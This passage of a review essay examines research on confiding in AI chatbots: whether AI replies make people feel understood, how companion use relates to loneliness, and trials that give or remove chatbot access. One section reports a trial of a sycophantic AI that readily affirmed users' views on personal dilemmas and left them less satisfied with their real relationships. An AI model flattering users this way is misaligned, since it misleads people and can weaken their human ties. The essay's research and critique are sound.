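Because a person wrote every reply, the experiment tested only the effect of what people believed about the listener. It found no evidence that people need to believe the listener is human to feel understood. But it couldn't show what happens when a program writes the replies and may misunderstand what the person said. Ho acknowledges that the result assumes chatbots reply as well as people, which they could not do in 2018. Today's language models come much closer.

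The study was also small, with 98 participants spread over four conditions, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. Each label had about 49 people, and a standard power calculation suggests that groups of that size would reliably reveal only differences of nearly 0.6 SD or more, so the study could easily have missed a modest loss of comfort.

Folk, Yu and Dunn (2024), in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, got a similar result from 801 people. Participants shared good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human, and who responded either supportively or less supportively. How they felt afterwards depended on the style of the response, not on whether they believed the partner was human. Sharing good news is less risky than confiding a problem, though, and the person sharing it may have less need to feel understood.

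In their second study, with 201 people, participants felt more socially connected after a supportive conversation with ChatGPT than after a conversation with a less supportive human. This shows that a good response can outweigh the advantage of being human, if there is one. It doesn't show that ChatGPT equals a supportive human, because the human in the comparison was less supportive. The comparison is still useful because friends can be mediocre listeners too, for example when they are tired and looking at their phones. Folk's earlier thesis on the same question, *Is a good bot better than a mediocre human?*, describes this comparison in its title.

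### When knowing it is a machine reduces the comfort

Other experiments did find that confiding in a chatbot helped less. Meng and Dai (2021), in *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, had people discuss something stressful in their own lives with a chatbot or a human partner. The partner offered emotional support, talked about its own experiences, did both or did neither. Emotional support reduced stress and worry by making the partner seem more supportive. It still helped when it came from a chatbot, but it had less effect on how supportive the partner seemed.

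A partner's talk about its own experiences helped only if the partner was also supportive, in which case the support reduced worry more. A chatbot that offered no support and only talked about itself reduced stress even less than one that didn't respond to the person's stress at all. Later findings on chatbots that disclose things about themselves are mixed, according to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*. Folk and colleagues also found, in a third study with 401 people, that a chatbot may lose some of its relative benefit when it claims to be too human.

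Human listeners may also be better at changing how someone sees a problem. In *Mediated social support for distress reduction*, people rated an ideal chatbot as warm and competent as a human helper, but the human did more to make them rethink the stressful situation. This casts some doubt on the idea that a fairer view of a quarrel is equally useful whoever suggests it. Perhaps people consider a new interpretation more seriously when it comes from someone who has had quarrels of their own.

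*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) summarises the clearest evidence of a penalty for replies known to come from an AI, a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak. People felt more heard after reading replies by an AI than after reading replies by humans. But when they learned that a reply came from an AI, they felt less heard, even if the words were identical.

Kleinert and colleagues found something similar when they measured closeness. After reading the prepared answers, their students rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning more closeness. Among the 164 students who answered the deeper questions and believed their partner was human, average closeness was 4.48 with the AI's answers and 3.85 with human answers, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. This was probably because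 the AI's fictional students revealed more about themselves. In small talk, the human answers scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The team then compared these 164 students with 170 others who believed they were talking to an AI. Closeness averaged 4.17 in the first group and 3.72 in the second, a difference of about 0.25 SD. The published averages also imply that the AI's lead over human answers shrank from 0.63 points to roughly 0.05 when students thought they were talking to a machine. The paper's full title limits the AI's advantage to cases where it was "labelled as human", but the label's effect on that advantage was not statistically significant (p = .155), so the limit is less certain than the title suggests.

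Much of the penalty was there before the students had shared anything personal. They first rated their closeness after three warm-up questions about their name and age, where they lived and what they studied. Subtracting the later gains from the final scores suggests that students who expected a machine were already about 0.27 points behind. During the deeper questions, closeness rose by 1.03 points with a supposed AI and 1.21 with a supposed human, which widened the gap by another 0.18 points. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect what students thought of AI at the outset.

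These results are more about getting to know a stranger than getting relief from a problem. The partner's answers didn't depend on what the student had just written, so nobody was really listening. The team also left out people with mental health difficulties, who may have the most to confide.

### When knowing it is a machine helps

In contrast, Raveendhran and Foulk report that people sometimes got more comfort from a helper they believed was an AI. They trace this to low expectations of AI. In a pilot study, 199 American adults rated how capable they expected humans and AI systems to be of empathy and of harsh judgment, on scales from 1 to 7. Humans scored 6.4 for empathy and AI 2.7. For harsh judgment, humans scored 6.2 and AI 3.8. These expectations would explain why people fear a machine's judgment less, and they mean that even a little warmth from a machine can surprise people.

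Six studies with 3,341 people tested these ideas. In the first two, participants imagined arriving late for work at a university bookshop, listened to a recording of a rude supervisor, wrote about how it felt and then heard a supportive message. In the other four, they described a bad encounter from their own lives.

| Study | People | Who or what replied | Supposed or actual human helper | Result for AI compared with human |
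|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | Same recording for everyone | Supposed coworker | Less fear of judgment (0.44 SD), anxiety (0.57), stress (0.37) and negative feeling (0.28) |
| 2 | 1,099 | Same recording for everyone | Supposed coworker or hotline worker | Less fear of judgment (0.34 SD), anxiety (0.30), stress (0.27) and negative feeling (0.23) |
| 3 | 448 | GPT-3.5 Turbo or a person | Another online recruit | Less fear of judgment (0.43 SD), but no significant difference in anxiety, stress or negative feeling |
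| 4 | 499 | GPT-4o for everyone | Supposed hotline worker | Empathy exceeded expectations by more (0.28 SD) |
| 5 | 294 | GPT-4o for everyone | Supposed hotline worker | Empathy exceeded expectations by more (0.35 SD), and support seemed more effective (0.33) |
| 6 | 401 | GPT-4o or a person | Another online recruit | No significant difference in how effective support seemed |

When everyone got the same recording or talked to the same chatbot, people who believed the helper was an AI benefited more than those who believed it was a person. In studies 3 and 6, where real people did some of the helping, human and AI support helped about equally. The human helpers were ordinary recruits told to make someone feel better, and in study 3 they could send only one message. A trained or familiar listener might have helped more. The AI was GPT-4o, and a newer model might also have done better.

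Raveendhran and Foulk argue that AI support still improved well-being in study 3, by reducing fear of judgment. They rely on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The estimated benefit was roughly 0.1 points on a five-point scale, too small for a study of this size to detect reliably as an overall difference. The analysis assumes that less fear of judgment made people feel better, but people who felt better for some other reason might have worried less about how they came across.

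The empathy results also need to be read with care, because participants rated the helper's empathy against what they had expected, from 0 (less than expected) through 50 (as expected) to 100 (more than expected). Someone who expected little empathy from a chatbot and got slightly more could therefore give a higher rating than someone who expected, and got, even more empathy from a hotline worker. Raveendhran and Foulk acknowledge that such an advantage should shrink as people come to expect warmth from chatbots.

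The troubles were minor, such as rudeness from a stranger or a disagreement with a coworker, and participants rated their feelings immediately afterwards. Being told off by a supervisor is also the kind of event that makes people worry about looking foolish, so a machine's lack of judgment may help a grieving person less.

### Relief from loneliness over minutes and days

People who confide in an AI may want company as much as help with a specific problem. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, a chatbot posing as a human, a real person, YouTube or only their own thoughts. The chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as the real person did and better than YouTube. People also underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

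The team recruited 601 people online in April 2023 but analysed only 296, because the rest failed comprehension checks. Many seem to have failed because a check was confusingly worded, and the findings held when the team included everyone.

In another study, people who talked daily for a week to a companion that the team had built became less lonely by an average of 16 percentage points, De Freitas writes in the Greek newspaper To Vima. From day to day, they were 14 points less lonely than people who had no such conversations, but this figure doesn't compare the chatbot with a good human listener. Some of the 14 points may also come from having a daily task and the attention of a research team, since in the trials with trauma survivors even writing about a dull subject helped people more than being on a waiting list.

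Other experiments in the series address part of this problem. Disclosure and distraction alone could not explain the relief, and feeling heard was especially important. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a talk by De Freitas, describes the relief as temporary and as greater for lonelier people. The published studies show that loneliness dips repeatedly after use, but not that users become less lonely in the long run.

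A chatbot may match a human partner in a single conversation but not over a longer period. In a two-week trial with 296 first-year students, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, texting a randomly chosen fellow student reduced loneliness, while texting a chatbot did no better than keeping a journal. The chatbot did appear to ease negative mood. A fifteen-minute conversation may be long enough to feel heard but too short to start a friendship, which would explain why the stranger's advantage appeared only in the longer study.

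### Good words or someone who cares

One way to read these results is that people are comforted by the words themselves, whoever wrote them. On this view, the drop in comfort when people learn that a machine wrote the words is a prejudice, which will fade as they get used to confiding in machines. That would explain why response style mattered more to Folk's participants than whether the responder was human, and why the AI's replies did so well when people didn't know their source. It also fits an experiment in PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, in which a chatbot with a warm style gave people a greater sense of belonging than the same kind of chatbot with a neutral one. Kleinert's students seem to have had this prejudice too, since they felt less close to a supposed AI before the personal questions had started.

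The prejudice shows little sign of fading yet. Ho and colleagues found no penalty in 2018, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot, whereas Kleinert's team found one in data from 2024. The studies differ too much in size and method to establish a trend, but familiarity with chatbots had not removed the penalty by 2024. Also, if the same recording calms people more when they think it comes from an AI, the words can't be the whole explanation.

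Alternatively, confiding may help partly because somebody cares. A friend chooses to spend her evening listening, while a chatbot can produce the same kind words without giving anything up. This would explain why Meng and Dai's participants found human support more supportive, and why people in Yin's study felt less heard when they learned that an AI had replied. Kleinert and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may satisfy a concrete need such as pleasure, but not the need to feel genuine care. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* adds that chatbots can be responsive but make only superficial requests of their users, so a relationship with one lacks some of the benefits of a relationship with a person. If care does matter, the penalty for AI replies should last as long as people believe that machines don't care, however good the replies become.

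This account does not easily explain the experiments in which the label made no difference, and it is even harder to square with those in which people preferred the machine. But the human listeners in these experiments were strangers, imaginary coworkers or supposed hotline staff, who had little care to offer. A participant who believes that a stranger is a chatbot no longer fears the stranger's judgment, and that may matter more than losing the stranger's concern.

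Believing that the listener is a machine seems to reduce both the fear of confiding and the comfort it brings. Which effect is larger probably depends on the problem and on who the human listener would have been. A man ashamed of what he shouted at his brother may do as well with a chatbot as with a stranger, or better. He could lose more by choosing the chatbot over a friend who has known both brothers for twenty years, but the experiments provide almost no evidence of how much. Ho's design could measure this if close friends wrote the replies and some participants believed that the replies came from a chatbot.

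## Do people who confide in AI see less of their friends and family?

People who turn to AI for company are lonelier on average than people who don't. Loneliness seems to lead some people to AI, and there is weaker evidence that using AI then makes them lonelier. It is harder to say whether they also see less of their friends and family, because researchers have mostly asked people how lonely they feel and rarely how much time they spend with others.

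The evidence comes from people who chose how much to use AI. Following them through months of ordinary life can reveal things that a fifteen-minute experiment would miss, but several explanations for the findings remain possible.

### Why loneliness and AI use go together

In 2026 the polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third used AI as a companion, and this group reported more loneliness than the rest (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness led young people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explains the link.

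Using AI could make people lonely if it takes up evenings they would have spent with friends. Loneliness could also lead to AI use (reverse causation), since people who have nobody to talk to may be more likely to try a chatbot. A third possibility is that one event causes both. For example, a man who has quarrelled with his brother may be lonelier because he can no longer call him, and may use a chatbot more because he wants to talk about the quarrel, even if his loneliness and his chatbot use don't affect each other.

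At least three-quarters of the young people in the survey who used AI companions also had a strong in-person friendship, which counts against the idea that companions are mainly for people without friends. About 93% of all respondents reported at least one such friendship, and 33% used a companion. Even if all of the 7% without a strong friendship used one, they would make up only about a fifth of users. Users with a strong friendship may still confide in that friend less than they used to.

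How much people use a chatbot may also matter less than who they are. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Their model accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness, and the factors they identified included neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), social network size and problematic use. Everyone surveyed was a regular user, so the results can't be used to compare users with people who never use companion chatbots.

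### Following the same people for a year

Researchers can begin to separate whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use by surveying the same people more than once. Suppose two women are equally lonely in January, but one talks to a chatbot every day and the other never does. If the chatbot user is the lonelier of the two by May, and the same is true of many such pairs, then the chatbot use came before the extra loneliness. To test the other direction, researchers compare people who use chatbots equally in January but differ in how lonely they are, and check whether the lonelier ones use chatbots more by May. Both tests can come out positive, in which case loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

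Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia in this way for 12 months. In each of four surveys, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months. Social purposes included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. Between 26% and 30% said in each survey that they had used chatbots this way, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

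The results depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated at the next survey. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection.

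The difference has two plausible explanations. Chatbots might make people feel more isolated without changing their relationships much, perhaps because the conversations remind them of what they are missing. Alternatively, the result for the single question may still reflect reverse causation. One question measures loneliness imprecisely, so two people who give the same answer in January may not be equally lonely. If the lonelier of the two uses the chatbot more, her loneliness in May will look like an effect of the chatbot even though she was already lonelier in January.

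The broader measure might have missed a small effect because it changes less from one survey to the next. But it was sensitive enough to show that people tended to have lower social connection four months after a break-up. If chatbot use reduces social connection at all, the effect is probably smaller than that of a break-up, at least for the typical user.

Break-ups and other major life events did not predict greater chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link between chatbot use and isolation. Gradually worsening depression still could, because it could lead someone to turn to a chatbot first and feel cut off from people later.

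The surveys were four months apart, so they also can't show the order of events that happen close together, such as when someone has a lonely weekend, talks to a chatbot and then cancels dinner with a friend. Hedrih reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. The researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

Even with perfect data, the study would not show whether people saw less of their friends. Someone can feel more isolated while seeing friends just as often, for example because that time together has become less satisfying.

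### Character.AI users with few friends

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a group based at Stanford University, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters or create their own. Of these, 237 also shared their chats. The study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Only 11.8% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with them in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of the shared chat sessions and romantic role-play in 68.0%, so some of the confiding may have been part of a story.

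People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots had lower well-being than other users who used them as intensely. The difference was 0.48. The researchers call this a standardised coefficient, but the paper's other figures suggest it is in points on a seven-point scale. They measured well-being with six questions, three of which were about loneliness, social support and belonging, so the result may partly mean that people who go to a chatbot for company have less company elsewhere.

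Among the roughly 130 people who mainly wanted companionship, those who were one standard deviation more willing to disclose personal matters scored about 0.3 points lower on well-being. Among everyone else, people more willing to disclose scored slightly higher. This difference between the groups was not statistically significant when the team identified companionship users from their own descriptions of the relationship instead of their stated main reason.

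Confiding in a character might have made people unhappier, but people in distress also have more to confide. The most revealing conversations dealt largely with emotional distress (60.8%), and some concerned suicidal thoughts (18.0%) or substance use (17.5%). Many of these troubles must have begun before the conversations, such as the long-term mental health problems that some users linked to childhood trauma. A single survey cannot show whether talking to the chatbot made these troubles better or worse.

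Participants also reported how many close friends and relatives they had. Those with smaller networks were more willing to disclose to chatbots. They were also more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using them, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size. This fits the idea that people use AI to make up for a lack of human company. But single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to name companionship, and network size did not predict how much of people's chat history was about companionship.

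Zhang and colleagues found that companionship use was associated with lower well-being to about the same extent whatever the size of a person's social network. If AI companions made up for having few friends, the association should have been weaker for people with small networks. The estimated difference was 0.07 points per standard deviation of network size (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.28), so a modest difference in either direction remains possible.

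The result was different for intensity of use, a measure that combined time spent with how attached people were to the chatbots and how proud they were of using them. More intense users had higher well-being overall, and the link was strongest among people with few close relationships. The published coefficients imply that each standard deviation of intensity went with about 0.36 points higher well-being among people with small networks, compared with 0.14 points among people with large ones.

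People with small networks had lower well-being, but within that group the more intense chatbot users were better off. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks. The researchers interpret their results as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. The results could equally mean that chatbots help isolated people most, or that cheerful people are more willing to say they are proud of using a chatbot.

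### Less time with other people

The group's second study comes closer to testing whether AI takes people away from friends and family. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. In the second survey, they asked how much time per day people had spent interacting with others in person over the past week.

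People who were more willing to disclose to chatbots spent less time with other people. The standardised coefficient was −0.15, so someone one standard deviation more willing to disclose spent, on average, 0.15 standard deviations less time with people in person. The paper doesn't report how much in-person time varied. If it varied about as much as time spent with chatbots, which people reported on the same scale, the difference would be roughly ten minutes a day.

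Less time in person in turn went with lower well-being (a coefficient of 0.15). Multiplying the two links gives an estimated difference in well-being of about −0.02 SD associated with disclosure through in-person time. An effect of that size would be too small to notice in any one person's life. It could still matter if it were causal and applied to millions of users, or if it were concentrated in a few people who had largely stopped seeing others.

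Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as support for social displacement, the hypothesis that time and attention given to a technology reduce contact with people. But they measured in-person time only once, so they could not show that it had fallen for anyone. They also used disclosure from the same survey, so they could not tell whether people confided more in AI before or after they began seeing others less. Someone who had just moved to a new city, for example, might see fewer people and therefore tell a chatbot more.

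The analysis of in-person time controlled for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used chatbots. It did not directly control for how happy they had been a year earlier. Someone who was already depressed at the first survey might later withdraw from people and confide more in a chatbot, which would produce the same result even if confiding in the chatbot did not replace time with people.

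Part of the link may also come from the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, whom the team gave a disclosure score of zero. Among the 331 who still used them, the coefficient between disclosure and in-person time was −0.11, only just distinguishable from zero.

The question about in-person time covered classmates and coworkers as well as friends and family. A student who graduates, or an employee who starts working from home, could report hours less contact each day without losing any friends. Phone calls didn't count, although many people confide in their mothers mainly by phone. Disclosure was also measured indirectly, through questions about how easy and open it felt to tell chatbots personal things, not about how much people had told them.

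The findings are also less certain because almost 63% of the original participants did not return. Most dropped out because they were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the team had recruited them. Those who returned had been less intense users at the start and had lower well-being. The team adjusted statistically for such differences, but this cannot fully correct for differences that nobody measured. The study would underestimate the harm if people who became absorbed in their chatbots stopped answering surveys, and it could overestimate the harm if people who were doing well lost interest in surveys about chatbots.

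The results that follow people over time are weaker. Disclosure at the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later (−0.04) after the team accounted for earlier well-being and for disclosure at the second survey. Intense use at the first survey predicted more disclosure at the second (0.28), so people who use a chatbot heavily at first may come to confide in it more.

### Users who say AI helps their relationships

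Some users believe AI has brought them closer to other people. In a July 2026 poll for the British price-comparison service Uswitch, 21% of users said they opened up to friends and family more since turning to AI, while 16% said they did so less, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). These answers address the question more directly than a loneliness score does, because they are about confiding. But people are bad at judging what they would have done otherwise. For example, a man who has become more open since his divorce may credit the chatbot he started using in the same month.

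In the same poll, 17% of British adults, and 35% of those under 35, said they had told AI something they had never told another person. Some of them must have shared things they would otherwise have told no one, since people keep many secrets for years. Others may have felt enough relief to put off telling a friend. We can't tell from the poll how many people were in each group, but 12% said they confided in AI partly because they didn't want to burden the people in their lives, which suggests that some of them did have somebody to tell.

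In an October 2026 poll of 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, 21% said they used AI chatbots for personal guidance. Of these, 54% found AI more helpful than their family and friends, and another 30% found the two equally helpful, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. The foundation's director, Theo Bertram, says people also use AI to rehearse difficult conversations.

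The 54% is equally compatible with AI complementing friends and replacing them. Good advice from a chatbot might help someone repair a friendship, but people also tend to go back to whatever helped them most. The poll also compared helpfulness in general, and a person may find a chatbot better at wording an apology and a sister better at everything else. An earlier survey of 750 people in the United Kingdom, reported by Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, found that about one in five had at least once taken an AI's relationship advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend. Some of them may still have talked to the friend before following the AI's advice.

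The clearest accounts of AI leading to human conversations come from interviews. Researchers led by Aalto University in Finland interviewed 18 active users of AI companions, many of whom had turned to them during loneliness, grief or a break-up. According to the university's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, some practised hard conversations with the AI before having them with the real person, such as a supervisor at work. If they would otherwise have avoided the conversation, the AI added to their human contact. The interviews show that this happens, but they can't establish how often, and they didn't include people who had given up on their AI companion.

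But Talayeh Aledavood, one of the same researchers, also argues that constant, undemanding support from an AI makes human relationships seem more demanding by comparison: "Over time, people stop reaching out." The team also analysed public Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 users of the companion app Replika. They compared each person's language in the year before first mentioning the app with the year after, then compared those changes with the changes in similar people's posts.

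After first mentioning Replika, users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. Aalto University calls this one of the first long-term causal examinations of AI companions. The comparison rules out some explanations, such as a general rise in gloomy posts on Reddit. It is less able to rule out a crisis that began shortly before someone tried Replika, because matching people on a year of earlier posts may not account for a break-up the week before. The interviews suggest that such crises are a common reason for starting. Posts about loneliness also don't show how often someone saw friends.

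### Which comes first

The evidence that lonely people seek out AI is stronger than the evidence that AI makes people lonely. Folk and Dunn found the first pattern with both of their measures and the second with only one. The interviews with companion users also fit the first pattern, as does the finding that Character.AI users with small social networks were more willing to confide, though neither can establish it alone.

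However, not every kind of loneliness leads people to AI. Many of the Finnish team's interviewees said they had turned to an AI after a loss or break-up, but break-ups did not predict greater chatbot use in the year-long surveys. The Finnish team interviewed only people who had an AI companion, so their sample left out those who called a friend after a break-up instead. The surveys might also have missed a burst of chatbot use in the first weeks after a break-up if it faded before the next survey.

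Lonely people could turn to AI and become a little lonelier as a result, which could lead them to use it more. If this cycle were strong and common, average use should rise over time, but Hedrih reports that it did not change significantly over the year among Folk and Dunn's participants. That makes an escalating cycle unlikely for most users. It could still occur in a small group, because a few people withdrawing from everyone they knew would barely change an average across two thousand participants. Studies that randomly assign AI use can test whether AI causes any of the loneliness, provided they also include people who are already isolated.

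## What happens when AI is given or taken away at random?

Giving people a chatbot for three or four weeks has had little measurable effect on how lonely they are or how much time they spend with others. When researchers paid established ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, the users became slightly less lonely and saw more people. Most had used AI for work and information, though, so the result is only indirect evidence about confiding.

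Random assignment addresses the surveys' main weakness, which is that people chose how much to use AI. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 1,000 people to decide who gets a chatbot. Some have just been through a break-up and others are slowly becoming depressed, but the coin toss doesn't depend on either, so about half of these people should end up in each group. If the chatbot group is lonelier a month later by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause.

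Researchers can randomly give people AI or take it away, and the two kinds of experiment can produce different results. A trial that gives people a chatbot shows what happens when they start using one. A deactivation experiment pays randomly chosen users to stop and compares them with users who carry on, so it shows how AI affects people who already use it regularly. A woman who has asked ChatGPT about everything for two years may have lost the habit of ringing her sister, and a month-long trial of new users would miss that change. A two-week deactivation experiment could miss it too, because she may need longer to get the habit back.

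### Starting to use a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers satisfaction with friends, family and social life. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more.

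People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives (a correlation of 0.52), which they mostly thought were good. The paper's abstract calls this pattern a possible cause for concern, but if anything it is reassuring. It is also weak evidence that the chatbot actually changed people's social lives. People who saw it as humanlike did not score differently on the social health scale, and someone who enjoys a chatbot may both find it humanlike and credit it for a good month. Even among the people playing word games, those who attributed more of a mind to the games reported larger social effects (a correlation of 0.33).

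Guingrich and Graziano asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, so their trial tested the effect of a chatbot's company more than the effect of confiding in it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a six-week trial with more favourable results, in which college students with a wellness chatbot became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. But the comparison group had no activity, which probably made the chatbot look more effective than it was.

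A larger trial, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did vary how personal the conversations were. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4 (no more than about 0.04 SD). They were also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

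Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT. On average, participants became a little less lonely over the month and socialised a little less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial's best-known finding, that heavier users were lonelier and socialised less, has the same weakness as the surveys, because participants chose how long to talk. Their averages ranged from one minute a day to almost 28, and lonely people may have talked for longer.

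Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to examine whom people would rather talk to about personal issues. Over the month, preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. They also ran two experiments in which people chose a human or an AI listener and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had wanted a human. These are stated preferences, so people may still ring a friend when something goes wrong.

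*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the trial that comes closest to randomising confiding itself. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to discuss either their emotional and personal lives or British policy debates with a version of Llama, Meta's language model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also altered the model's internal workings so that some people got an AI that tried to build a relationship and others got a cooler, more formal one.

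The AI's warmth had no detectable effect on people's emotional health or on their social health, a measure combining loneliness with ties to friends and family. Social health was an estimated 0.04 SD higher with the warmer AI (95% CI −0.02 to 0.10), so the warmth is unlikely to have harmed it even slightly over a month.

The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters finished with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics. They also relied on the AI more, by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, and were 7.5 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues then compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. Those who discussed emotional matters were no worse off than these people, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off. This suggests the emotional conversations neither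 harmed nor helped people, though the team did not randomly assign people to the two studies. The trial also did not compare confiding in an AI with confiding in a friend or in nobody.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. One group had no chatbot. The other three had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with an AI that was sycophantic (it readily affirmed what they thought), neutral or challenging. People with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They also came closer to being as willing to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. But they spent about as much time with other people (a difference of −0.03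 SD).

The main comparisons are between the two kinds of AI, so they show the effect of flattery more than the effect of having an AI to talk to. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which people might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery is likely to matter most.

One of the team's shorter experiments, with 592 people, points to a way substitution could begin. After a single conversation with the sycophantic AI, people felt more strongly than those who had used the neutral one that they had already talked about their problem enough (0.26 SD). They also expected to need more effort to make themselves understood by the person they would normally ask (0.18 SD). People who feel they have talked enough about a problem have less reason to call a friend about it. If that happened often, though, time with others should have fallen during the three-week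 trial, unless people saw their friends as usual but didn't mention the problem.

In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to an AI about relationships for five days. Afterwards, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking friends or experts for advice. Every group used an AI, so something other than the AI could have caused this, such as spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

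### Giving up AI for two weeks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 306 Americans to go without AI for 14 days and 319 to go without it for one day. All 625 used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Both groups had agreed to abstain and filled in the same surveys, so they differed mainly in how long they went without AI. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

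Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. A difference of that size would put about 54% of the 14-day group below the one-day group's median loneliness. Based on the published p-value (0.028), the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD.

The 14-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). In daily surveys they reported interacting with more people, and the gap between the groups widened over time. They did not spend significantly more time socialising on average, but that gap widened too. This widening is consistent with people gradually returning to old habits, since a burst of enthusiasm at the start would have faded. Neither emotional state nor time spent working changed significantly.

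Two weeks after the trial, 442 people answered another survey, and the 14-day group was 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group. This does not show that the benefit had grown, because fewer people answered and the team analysed the results differently. It isn't clear what sustained the benefit, because the 14-day group said they were still using AI less, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the two groups.

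When asked how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the 14-day group described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. Some (9.2%) said they had more free time or fewer distractions. Another 7.7%, or about 20 of the 263 people in this group who completed the final survey, said they had turned to other people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Their answers are the most direct evidence of substitution in any of these trials, but they are describing from memory what they would have done with AI.

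### Could something else explain the result?

People in a trial may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Someone who has gone without AI for two weeks and answered questions almost daily about whom they met could easily guess. The one-day group reduces this problem but does not remove it, because one day is hardly long enough to expect a change. However, if people had simply been making abstaining sound good, they would probably have reported feeling happier too, and they did not. They might still have exaggerated how much they saw other people, and Zhao and colleagues had no independent record of those meetings to check against.

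Payment is another possible explanation. People earned an $80 bonus for abstaining for 14 days, compared with $5.71 for one day. The extra money could have paid for a few evenings out, or made people think more kindly of the trial. It probably also kept more people in the trial, since 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the final survey and only 74.3% of the one-day group did. If the people who left the one-day group had improving social lives, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. The team found similar effects after adjusting for who had dropped out, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

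Other problems would make the effect look too small. In the 14-day group, 19% of those who completed the final survey had used AI at some point when they were supposed to abstain. The one-day group had also given up AI briefly.

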